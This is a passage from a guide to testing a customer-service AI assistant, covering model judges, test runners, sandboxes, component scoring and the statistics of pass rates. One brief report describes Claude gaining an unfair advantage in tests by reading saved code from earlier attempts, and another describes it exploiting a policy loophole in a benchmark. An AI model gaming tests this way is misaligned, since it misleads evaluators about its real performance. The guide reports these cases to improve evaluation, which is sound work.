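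When a model judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of cases after the answers were swapped, though several newer judges in *Reliability without Validity* had very little order bias. Yan recommends running every comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. But swapping lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three models on the deliberately tricky examples in *Judging the Judges*. Having the judge mark one answer at a time avoids the problem, but it may still prefer whichever option comes first when choosing a mark, so Ashktorab and colleagues also shuffle the options.

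Even without these biases, a judge may be less reliable than the experts it replaces. Patel and colleagues cite PHMForge, an industrial benchmark whose researchers compared a judge with people on 30 scenarios. Agreement for the judge was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among people. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance, but it also works with more than two raters. Thirty scenarios is a small sample, and judges vary widely. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

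### Whether a judge is worth having

Supporters of model judges compare them with the human reviewers they would replace. Yan has often seen kappas of only 0.2 to 0.3 between human reviewers, who can miss up to half of the defects after reading hundreds of outputs. Those figures come from experience with ordinary annotation, which may explain why they are so much worse than the experts' agreement in PHMForge. A model judge can mark hundreds of answers in minutes without fatigue. Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks building its harness and then ran dozens of experiments in the next two, which would have been impossible if it had waited for human labels after every change.

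Patel and colleagues argue that a leaderboard scored by a model judge may measure the judge as much as the systems, and that rankings shift when the judge changes. Chehbouni and colleagues add that model judges are so easy to set up that people skip defining and validating a measure, or assume that a judge validated in one study will work in another.

Correcting a judge also takes labels from experts, who could instead use that time to measure the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven corrected judges. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough that correcting it gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

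The supplier's judge gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate than expert labels alone. With 440 expert labels, its corrected estimate ranged from 5.5% to 13.8%. If experts read 440 random conversations and found the same failure rate, the range would be about 6.6% to 12.1%. The judge is still useful for comparing the many small changes made during development, when nobody could label every run. For a single estimate before a release, the supplier would do better to have experts read a random sample.

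### Letting the judge choose what experts read

A judge can also save experts time by finding conversations for them to read. Of the 120 conversations that the supplier's judge flagged, about 75 are real failures. Experts would find about 11 failures in 120 random conversations.

The experts should also read some that the judge passed, because about 19 failures are among those 880. Suppose they read all 120 flagged conversations and a random 200 of the others, and find 75 failures in the first group and 4 in the second. The estimate for all 1,000 is

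75 + 880 × 4 ÷ 200 = 93 failures, or 9.3%

This calculation doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity. A worse judge would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. For 320 readings, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if the experts had read 320 randomly chosen conversations.

The supplier shouldn't rely only on a judge that misses one in five failures to catch the most serious ones. Besides running the code check for the emergency number, it can have experts read every test conversation in which a customer mentions medical equipment, whatever the judge's verdict.

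### Documenting the judge

*LLJ Cards* proposes a written record for every judge. Its 45 questions fall under five headings, or cards. The supplier's record for the judge of payment-plan explanations might begin like this:

| Card | What it records | Part of the supplier's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The use, the known risks, the cases and the people involved | Used before each release; a missed failure can leave a customer deeper in debt |
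| Evaluation criteria | What the team wants to assess, how it chose the criteria and what they miss | Covers whether the assistant mentions current bills, not whether the customer understands |
| Prototyping | The models and prompts tried, the test data and the reason for stopping | Four prompts tried; includes conversations on which two advisers disagreed |
| Pipeline | The exact model, its version and settings, the full prompt, the cost and the scoring rule | Model version and date of access; returns pass or fail |
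| Evaluation | How the team validated the judge, its limits and the harm that wrong results could do | Sensitivity 0.80 on 40 failures; not yet tested in Polish |

Chehbouni and colleagues recommend running a pilot study during prototyping, on a small mix of random and hard cases. The team can then find vague criteria before paying to score thousands of conversations. Because a provider may update or withdraw a model without notice, the team also needs a pipeline card that records changes to the assistant and the judge. If the pass rate jumps, the team can check the card to see which one changed.

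Some of the questions could lead a team not to use a judge, such as whether it should be evaluating the quality at all and what harm could come from acting on a wrong score. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around three uses of judges (summarising text, making models safer and labelling data) and caution that the cards may not suit every other use. They offer no evidence yet that teams that complete the cards build more accurate judges.

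The cards cover how the team validated its judge but don't require particular figures. The supplier could add Fiedler's more specific checklist for reporting judge results to the evaluation card. The checklist covers the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, the number of labelled examples, and whether the error rates come from the same version of the product the judge is now scoring.

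## Running the tests on the whole product

The electricity supplier now has test cases and scorers. It also needs a runner that keeps enough evidence to explain each result. For each case, the runner

1. loads a fixed version of the case, so that nobody can change its wording between runs without leaving a record,
2. sets up a clean environment, with a new test account, a copy of the policy documents and a clock that shows the date in the case,
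3. runs the real pipeline, meaning the code, prompts, retrieval and tools that customers will use, with a simulated customer if the case needs one,
4. stores the trace and the final state of the test systems,
5. runs the scorers, and
6. compares the result with the baseline, which is usually the version that is live now.

In outline, the program is a short loop:

```
for case in load_cases("payment plans", version=14):
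    for assistant in [live_version, new_version]:
        env = create_environment(case.starting_state)
        trace, error = run(assistant, case, env)
        save(case, assistant, trace, env.final_state, error)

        if error came from the test set-up:
            run this case again later
        else:
            save(run_scorers(case, trace, env.final_state))

        delete(env)

compare(live_version, new_version, by=[user_group, workflow, check])
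```

The loop saves the trace before it scores anything, so the team can correct a faulty scorer and rescore old runs without running the assistant again. It also runs both versions on the same cases, so the team can compare them case by case. If the number of passes rises from 540 to 543, the new version may have fixed 15 cases and broken 12 others, and somebody should read those 12.

The team also needs a rule for crashes. If the copy of the billing system never started, the case hasn't tested the assistant, and the team should rerun it. If the assistant crashed, the case has failed, because a customer would have got no answer. The team shouldn't drop every case that ends in an error, because long conversations probably crash most often, and dropping them would raise the score by removing the hardest cases.

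### What each run should record

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Case | Identifier, version, user group and starting state |
| Assistant | Exact model and settings, system prompt, retrieval software and documents, tool definitions, code version |
| Environment | Date on the clock, permissions, and any faults the test introduced on purpose |
| Simulated customer | Model, version and instructions |
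| Events | Full trace, final state, time taken, cost, errors and retries |
| Scores | Version of each scorer, its verdict and explanation, and any later correction |

Settings that look trivial can change a score by several points. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), institutes in the United States, the UK and Singapore ran the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems and got results that differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and their logs, without which they could hardly have found the cause. Their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on output length. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

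*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes similar records for tests of Dropbox Dash, an assistant that searches a company's files. Each test records the model, the exact version of the retrieval software and a hash of the prompt, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the prompt.

Changes to scores also need to be recorded. Inspect is an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a user who changes a score in Inspect can record their name and reason, and the software keeps the original score. If the supplier's debt adviser overrules the model judge on a case, anyone who reads the results later can see both verdicts.

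### Keeping the test close to production

A test set-up is usually tidier than the live product, and each bit of tidying can make the task easier:

| What the assistant deals with | In production | A tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Four years of bills, an old payment plan and outdated policy documents | One unpaid bill and the current policy |
| Formatting | Three short messages with typing errors | One neat paragraph |
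| Tools | Slow replies, time-outs and cryptic error codes | Instant, complete answers |
| Permissions | Access only to the account of the customer who passed the identity check | Access to every account |
| Surrounding logic | Software that shortens long conversations, retries failed calls and sends flagged customers to staff | A direct call to the model |

The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of policy questions correctly when retrieval finds the right document, and 20% when it doesn't. In a test with 50 current documents, retrieval finds the right one for 196 of 200 questions, and the assistant answers about 187 correctly. The live collection also holds thousands of old and nearly identical documents, and retrieval finds the right one for only 160 of the 200 questions. The assistant then answers 160 correctly, so accuracy drops from 93.5% to 80% with the same model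 and prompt.

GitHub kept distracting material in its tests of credential scanning so that the test pipeline would match the live one. Its engineers warn that when the two differ, a strong score may only show that the test was easier.

A poor set-up can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" because the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic therefore doesn't trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. The supplier could start with the failed cases and ask whether a competent member of staff would have passed them.

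### Testing actions without real consequences

Each attempt needs a fresh copy of everything the assistant can change, such as payment plans, notes and letters. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved code history from earlier attempts. Shared data can also make tests fail. If 20 tests run at once on one test account, one may create a payment plan just before another checks that the account has none.

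The Working Prototype's *how to do agentic evals* adds that a test must suppress anything that would reach the outside world, or it could send a real message. For the supplier, that includes text messages, letters, card payments and alerts to call-centre staff. Removing these tools from the test would change the model's input and perhaps its behaviour. It is better to connect them to a substitute that accepts each request and sends nothing, but stores the request so the team can check what would have been sent. As a second safeguard, the test system should have no passwords for live systems and no route to them. Then, if somebody forgets to replace a connection, the test will fail without sending anything.

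A sandbox, an enclosed environment in which an agent can run code safely, can isolate the agent too much. UK AISI found that some existing sandboxes cut the agent off from the internet or the file system. Tests in them can't show how an agent that needs either would behave in use. UK AISI built its own set of sandboxes, which allow different degrees of access.

Scoring should begin with the outcome. For the customer who owes £240, the software can compare the test systems before and after the conversation. The only differences should be one new plan, a note on the account and a stored confirmation letter. A check that looked only for the plan would miss the error if the assistant had also cancelled the customer's direct debit.

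Deciding how strictly to check the steps is harder. Anthropic found that requiring a particular sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents often find valid routes that the designers hadn't thought of. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. The supplier's tests should allow the assistant to read the balance and the policy in either order, but they should check that the customer passed the identity check before hearing any account details and agreed to the plan before the assistant created it. The supplier owes the customer those steps even if the final plan is correct.

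Sometimes a test rejects a good result because the assistant reached it in an unexpected way. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, this gave the customer a better solution, but a real airline might object. If the supplier's assistant finds a loophole in the rules on instalments, the person responsible for those rules should decide whether the case passes.

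### Why teams often can't act on their results

van der Maden and colleagues grouped what their 19 practitioners do into ten practices:

| Practice | People who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal first checks ("vibe checks") | 12 | Trying a prompt on several fictional characters and marking the answers out of ten |
| User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down; asking people to think aloud |
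| Work with experts | 15 | Lawyers checking legal answers |
| Automated tests | 13 | A model judge comparing answers with retrieved documents |
| Turning broad qualities into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 | Using F1 because colleagues can follow a single number |
| Making ad hoc methods reusable | 11 | An in-house test platform |
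| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | A workshop on what each person means by quality |
| Documenting methods | 6 | A shared library of prompts |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Getting into early design meetings |

Most of these people collected plenty of evidence, but 17 had trouble using it, partly because the results were vague, as an earlier section described, and partly because they couldn't locate the fault. A poor answer can come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the retrieval or a combination of them. One practitioner asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another described writing a new set of tests just to find the cause, and a third sometimes found it easier to start from scratch. Documentation was the rarest practice, which probably makes the problem worse, because a team without records can't look up what changed before the score fell.

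The researchers suggest three remedies. First, teams can plan for evaluation while designing the product, noting how each component is most likely to fail, how they would notice the failure and what they could adjust. Second, they can keep a shared log of what they observe and review it regularly with experts who explain why an answer is wrong. Third, they can change one variable at a time and record the date, the effect and whether they kept the change.

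These ideas come from earlier research and from teams that seemed to be coping well, and the study didn't test whether the ideas work. It relied on people's own accounts of what they did, given in interviews between February and May 2025. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and conferences, so the sample may leave out teams that had given up on formal evaluation.

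### Scoring each part separately

A more direct way to locate a fault is component testing, which Resaro used on the Singapore Airlines assistant. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends evaluating retrieval and generation separately, and measuring the success rate of each tool. For the supplier's 200 policy questions with the live document collection, separate scores would give:

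| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval found the right document | 152 | 8 |
| Retrieval missed it | 8 | 32 |

Unlike the overall score of 80%, the table shows what to fix. A model that never misread a document would correct only the eight wrong answers in the top row. Better retrieval could correct about 30 of the 32 in the bottom row, if the assistant answered those questions as accurately as those in the top row. The team can check that assumption by giving the model the right document for the 40 questions where retrieval missed it. If it then answers about 38 correctly, retrieval is the main problem. If it still gets most of them wrong, the documents may be unclear or the questions unusually hard.

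A team can also score the parts of tool use separately, as in the step-by-step checks on the order-cancellation agent. If the electricity assistant chooses the payment-plan tool in 98% of the cases that need it but sends the wrong start date in 15%, the team should check how the tool's description explains dates before paying for a stronger model.

Dropbox's engineers use a written guide that works the same way. If the right document is missing from the retrieval logs, they look at retrieval. If the document was there but the model ignored it, they check the prompt and whether the software cut off part of the text. They also consider whether the judge marked the answer wrongly, and rerun the judge on examples that people have labelled.

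The separate scores explain the overall result, but the release still depends on the complete conversations.

### How a better prompt can lower the score

Commey tested the common assumption that adding general instructions to a prompt can only help. The test used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a desktop computer. Each model was given 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting information in a strict data format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. A case passed only if it met every check.

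| Cases passed | Simple baseline | General rules added to the user's message | Full "improved" system prompt | General guidance written to respect each task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

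(A fifth prompt, which added a short reminder to follow instructions, changed little.)

The general rules cut Qwen's passes on the document task from 26 of 30 to 9, but raised its extraction score from 4 to 22. Its total across all three tasks went from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a team that looked only at the total would have thought the rules did almost nothing. The full prompt is a more dangerous example because it raised Qwen's total from 50 to 65, which looks like a clear success, while the document score fell from 26 to 16. Unlike Qwen, Llama did slightly better on the document task with the general rules.

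The experiment shows that such trade-offs can happen, but not how common they are. Both models are small and old by late 2026, and larger ones may be less sensitive. Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, generated many of the cases from templates and ran each case once per prompt. The document checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so they didn't test whether the sources supported an answer. The extraction gains partly reflect a weak baseline, which often put extra text around the data. The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance.

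Kulkarni and colleagues at Dropbox were surprised by how many regressions (things that used to work and then stopped) came from edits to prompts rather than from new models. Changing a single word could sharply reduce citation accuracy.

The supplier's new version changes both the model and the system prompt, so a comparison with the live version can't separate their effects. Four runs on the same 200 cases can:

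| Cases passed, out of 200 | Old prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 176 | 180 |
| **New model** | 186 | 178 |

The planned release, with both changes, passes only two more cases than the live version. The new model with the old prompt passes ten more. The revised prompt improved the old model's results but seems to lower the new one's, perhaps because it contains instructions that the new model doesn't need.

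### What the available tools do

Several tools can run the loop and store the results:

| Tool | What it provides | What the supplier would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs cases in sandboxes, limits time and cost, stores detailed logs, and includes over 200 public tests | Write the cases and scorers, connect the assistant and build a copy of the billing system |
| Moonshot | Ready-made tests for invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile prompts | Test everything that depends on its own policies, accounts and tools |
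| Langfuse | Records traces, manages test sets and scores stored or live conversations; runs on a company's own servers | Write the cases and criteria, and build the test environment |
| Phoenix | Records traces, helps with debugging and evaluates stored or live conversations | Decide what counts as a failure, and build the test environment |
| Harbor | Runs many agent tests at once in separate containers | Make the containers behave like production, and write the tasks and scorers |

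UK AISI's *Inspect* is the closest to a complete runner. Each test combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answer and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to a model or an outside agent, so the supplier could put its whole assistant there. The supplier should check the defaults, though, because one of the standard scorers uses the model under test to judge its own answers unless the user names another model. An example in the guide also gives an agent three attempts at a puzzle, whereas a customer would see the first wrong answer.

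Moonshot needs less preparation but covers less of what the supplier cares about. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists Moonshot's tests, most of which come from public benchmarks. The test of factual accuracy includes 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and US history, and 276 questions about Singapore. None of these questions would show that the assistant had invented a rule about late payment. The tests for hateful or criminal content are more useful to the supplier, because what counts as a bad answer varies less between companies.

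Anthropic advises choosing a framework quickly and spending the effort on the test cases, and notes that some teams use simple scripts. Spreadsheets worked poorly for Dropbox because two people could run the same test with slightly different prompts and have no reliable way to see what had changed, so the team moved to Braintrust, a platform that stores every run. The supplier will probably find a realistic copy of the billing system the hardest part to build, and none of these tools provides one.

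### Which tests to run when

Dropbox runs about 150 carefully chosen questions whenever an engineer proposes a change, and gets results in under ten minutes. Some of the questions have no answer in the files, and some are in languages other than English. After the engineer merges the change, Dropbox runs the same questions again, along with quick checks of speed and cost. Before release, it runs larger and more varied sets, and engineers review 5% to 10% of the regression cases by hand. A change that misses a threshold can't go forward.

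Google's engineers recommend against blocking a change because of one run, since a model's answers vary. They prefer to run tests in batches and watch the trend. They have a point: if an assistant passes each of 150 cases 99% of the time, it will pass all 150 in only 22% of runs. A rule that required a perfect result would block most harmless changes. Dropbox largely avoids this by setting thresholds for its scores, and the supplier can also treat different checks differently:

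| When | What runs | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Ordinary software tests, and about 150 development cases from all workflows and user groups | A failed software test blocks the change, as does a pass rate below the threshold; a missing payment plan or emergency number blocks it until someone has read the trace |
| Every night | All development cases, several times each | The team investigates falls that last more than a night or two |
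| Before a release | The 600 held-back cases and the held-back half of the challenge set, on both the live and the new version | The release rule applies |

The ordinary software tests don't need the model. For example, a test can make the billing system time out and check that the connecting code passes on an error instead of an empty result. This test takes a fraction of a second and should give the same answer every time, so there is no reason to wait for a release to run it.

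The 600 held-back cases should stay out of the daily tests even if the developers never see the conversations. If the team scored 50 small changes on them and kept the one with the highest score, part of its lead would be luck, as with the private variants on Arena.

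## How many cases are needed and how sure the results are

The electricity assistant passes 180 of the 200 cases for vulnerable customers. If the team had drawn a different 200 conversations from the same traffic, it might have passed 174 or 186. A team that ignores this variation, called sampling error, may release a version that scored well only because of which cases were drawn.

### The interval around a pass rate

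The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. For 180 passes in 200 cases, it is 2.1 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the pass rate gives a 95% confidence interval, here 86% to 94%. If the team repeated the test many times with new random cases, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true pass rate.

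This method assumes that the average of many independent results follows a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for small tests. For 27 passes out of 30, the interval runs from 79% to 101%. For 30 out of 30, the standard error is zero, which would mean the assistant's true pass rate is certain to be 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method does worse near 100%, where a product close to release should be. If an assistant truly passes 98% of conversations, intervals from 100 random cases would contain that rate about 87% of the time. There is a 13% chance that the 100 cases include no failure, and the team would then report a 100% pass rate with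 no margin of error.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method works with thousands of cases. But the Wilson interval, which they recommend as one alternative, is just as easy to compute and works for small sets too. It consists of the true pass rates that would make the observed result unsurprising:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

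For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 27 passes out of 30, the centre is (0.9 + 0.064) ÷ 1.128 = 0.855 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0030 + 0.0011) ÷ 1.128 = 0.111. The interval therefore runs from 74% to 97%. With 180 passes out of 200, the interval runs from 85% to 93%.

With only 30 vulnerable customers in a proportional sample, a 90% pass rate among them could come from an assistant that fails as many as one in four or as few as one in thirty. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many cases.

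The supplier's reweighted estimate for all traffic is 5,500 failed conversations a month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,800. Most of that uncertainty comes from the English group, where only eight cases failed and each one represents 400 conversations. None of these intervals allows for unrepresentative cases or wrong labels, and a model judge's errors would widen them.

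### Failures too rare to see

Even when a test finds no failures, its results put an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the assistant fails a share f of conversations, the chance that 300 independent cases all pass is (1 − f)^300. That chance falls to 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, which is the upper 95% confidence limit. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

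About 500 conversations a month are with medically dependent customers in a power cut, so the limits for a missed emergency are:

| Cases with no missed emergency | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Missed emergencies a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 70 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 or 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every two months |

The assistant could pass all 20 or so such cases in the supplier's set and still miss 70 emergencies a month.

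Showing that the failure rate is below 1% is harder than it looks from the table, because even a good assistant sometimes fails. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. With about 780 cases, the supplier could see up to three failures and still keep the upper limit below 1%, and the same assistant would do so about four times in five. The number of cases needed rises quickly with each failure. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents trained by trial and error, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

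The emergency line would take six months to receive 3,000 real conversations, and synthetic cases are especially unreliable for emergencies. After fixing a failure, the supplier would need 300 new cases before it could claim the 1% limit.

Changing the product may therefore help more than extra tests would. Ordinary software could show a fixed message in every power-cut chat, telling anyone who relies on medical equipment which number to call. The team could check that message with a conventional test, and the customer would no longer depend entirely on the model recognising the emergency.

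### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the live version passed 170 of the 200 cases and the new one passes 180:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Live version passes** | 160 | 10 |
| **Live version fails** | 20 | 10 |

The new version has fixed 20 cases and broken 10. The other 170 had the same result under both versions, so they don't help show which is better, and McNemar's test leaves them out. If the versions were equally good, each of the 30 changed cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would be about 10%. This two-sided p-value is too high to meet the usual 5% standard. A p-value of 10% does not mean that the new version has a 90% chance of being better.

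The number of changed cases can alter the conclusion even when the net gain is the same. If the new version had fixed 12 cases and broken 2, the net gain would still have been ten cases, but the p-value would have been 0.013.

The gain of five percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.3. If the team had tested the versions on two separate sets of 200 cases, the interval would have been −1.5 to +11.5. Miller calls this extra precision "free". It arises because many of the same cases are easy or hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

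Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases a comparison needs. For pass-or-fail results and one run per case, it is roughly

cases needed = 7.85 × share of cases that change ÷ (difference to detect)²

The factor of 7.85 is set for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If 15% of cases change, as they did here, it takes about 120 cases to detect a ten-point difference, about 470 for five points and about 2,900 for two points. With 200 cases per group, the supplier can reliably detect only differences of nearly eight points or more.

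Some of those 30 changes may have nothing to do with the new version. To find out, the team can run the live version twice on the same cases and count how many results change.

### Running the same case again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. A single agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but setting it to zero did not remove the variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score, because the team would then be testing a model that behaves differently from the one customers use.

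If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. The developers of *τ-bench* (2024) proposed this kind of measure for customer-service agents. Called pass^k, it is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. That average can be far above 43%, because some cases are much easier than others:

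| Mix of cases | Average pass rate | All eight runs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| 80% of cases always pass and 20% pass half the time | 90% | 80% |
| 90% of cases always pass and 10% always fail | 90% | 90% |

Real agents usually fall between the extremes. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 63.5% of tasks per run and 49.1% five times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 10%.

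Agents with similar averages can also differ greatly in consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and Kimi K3 in 57.4%, but Claude succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% for Kimi.

Most customers have one conversation about a problem, so the supplier can use the average pass rate to estimate how many failures to expect. The repeated figure shows how many kinds of request the assistant handles dependably, and the cases that pass only sometimes are good ones to investigate. Even if a case passes all eight times, the assistant could still fail it up to 31% of the time, by the calculation used for rare failures.

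### When to buy more runs and when to buy more cases

Extra runs reduce the luck within each case. They can't reduce the luck in which cases the team happened to choose. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two:

variance of the pass rate = (variance between cases + variance within cases ÷ runs) ÷ cases

In the middle row of the table above, the variance between cases is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and the variance within them is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Running 200 cases once gives a margin of about 4.2 percentage points. Running them five times each reduces it to 3.1, and more repeats could not bring it below about 2.8. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different cases would reduce the margin to 1.9.

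A team that treated 200 cases run five times as 1,000 independent results would also report 1.9, which is much too small. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting results on new problems.

How much it helps to repeat each case depends on how many cases have uncertain outcomes. In an example by Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can narrow the confidence interval by up to 42%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. About 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs. Results may vary more in long conversations. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range coding agent ran 32 scenarios five times each, and 16 of them had mixed results.

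Cost can reverse the preference for new cases. If a case costs £10 to write and 20p to run, the formula that Zhou, Wen and colleagues give for the best number of runs is

√(variance within × cost of a case ÷ (variance between × cost of a run)) = √(0.05 × 10 ÷ (0.04 × 0.20)) = 7.9

£2,000 would buy 196 cases run once, with a margin of 4.2 points, or 172 cases run eight times, with a margin of 3.2 points. If the team can instead take cases cheaply from stored conversations, it should run more cases, each fewer times.

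For some questions, adding more test cases helps little. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They scored the reliability of each benchmark's rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (a model plus its agent harness), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because some models do better with one harness and some with another. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the increase would have been from 0.148 to 0.153.

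The estimates are rough because most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, but the reasoning is sound. Adding tasks can't show how a model would perform in software that nobody tried. The supplier can therefore use more cases to decide between two versions of its own assistant, but not to establish which model is better for customer service in general. It may need more than a few dozen cases to separate its two versions, despite the high figures for complete systems, because the benchmarks compared systems that differed much more.

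### Cases that come from the same source

The calculations so far assume independent cases. If the supplier makes 200 cases by rewording 40 conversations five times each, a version that misunderstands one conversation will probably fail several of its variants. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with

equivalent independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases from each source and r is how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.5, the 200 cases are worth 200 ÷ 3, or about 67. The interval around 180 passes then widens from 85%–93% to 80%–95%.

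*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The value of r was 0.74, because changing the names and numbers in a problem barely changes its difficulty. For software tasks grouped by project, r was only 0.04, so a shared source does not always add much uncertainty.

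Miller proposes a clustered standard error, which accounts for how results from the same source vary together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. But the correction needs a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a test with only ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered standard errors unreliable in small tests.

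The supplier should count a conversation as one case, however many turns it has, and group all variants of a conversation when it calculates a confidence interval. It should also group variants when it estimates how often rare failures occur. If 300 emergency cases are rewordings of 30 situations, passing all 300 may show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### Checking many groups at once

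With three user groups and four workflows, the supplier's report has 12 combinations. If the new version is no different from the old one and the team tests each combination at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. A Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 12, the second with 0.05 ÷ 11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

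A correction like this is right when the team is looking for any group that has changed, but it is unnecessary when the release requires every group to pass its own test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains that a version harming one group can get through only if that group's own test wrongly passes it, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. Requiring every group to pass also makes good versions fail more often. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing in each of three groups, it passes all three only about half the time.

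Testing many versions on the same set of cases requires a correction. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a team tested 100 harmful versions on one set of cases and released any that passed. Without a correction, it released a harmful version 97.5% of the time.

### Better, or no worse

If a new version is cheaper or faster, the supplier only needs to show that its answers are not worse than the old version's by more than a set margin. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends fixing the margin before seeing the data, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice. A margin of three percentage points would allow up to 150 more failures a month among vulnerable customers, or 2,400 more among those writing in English.

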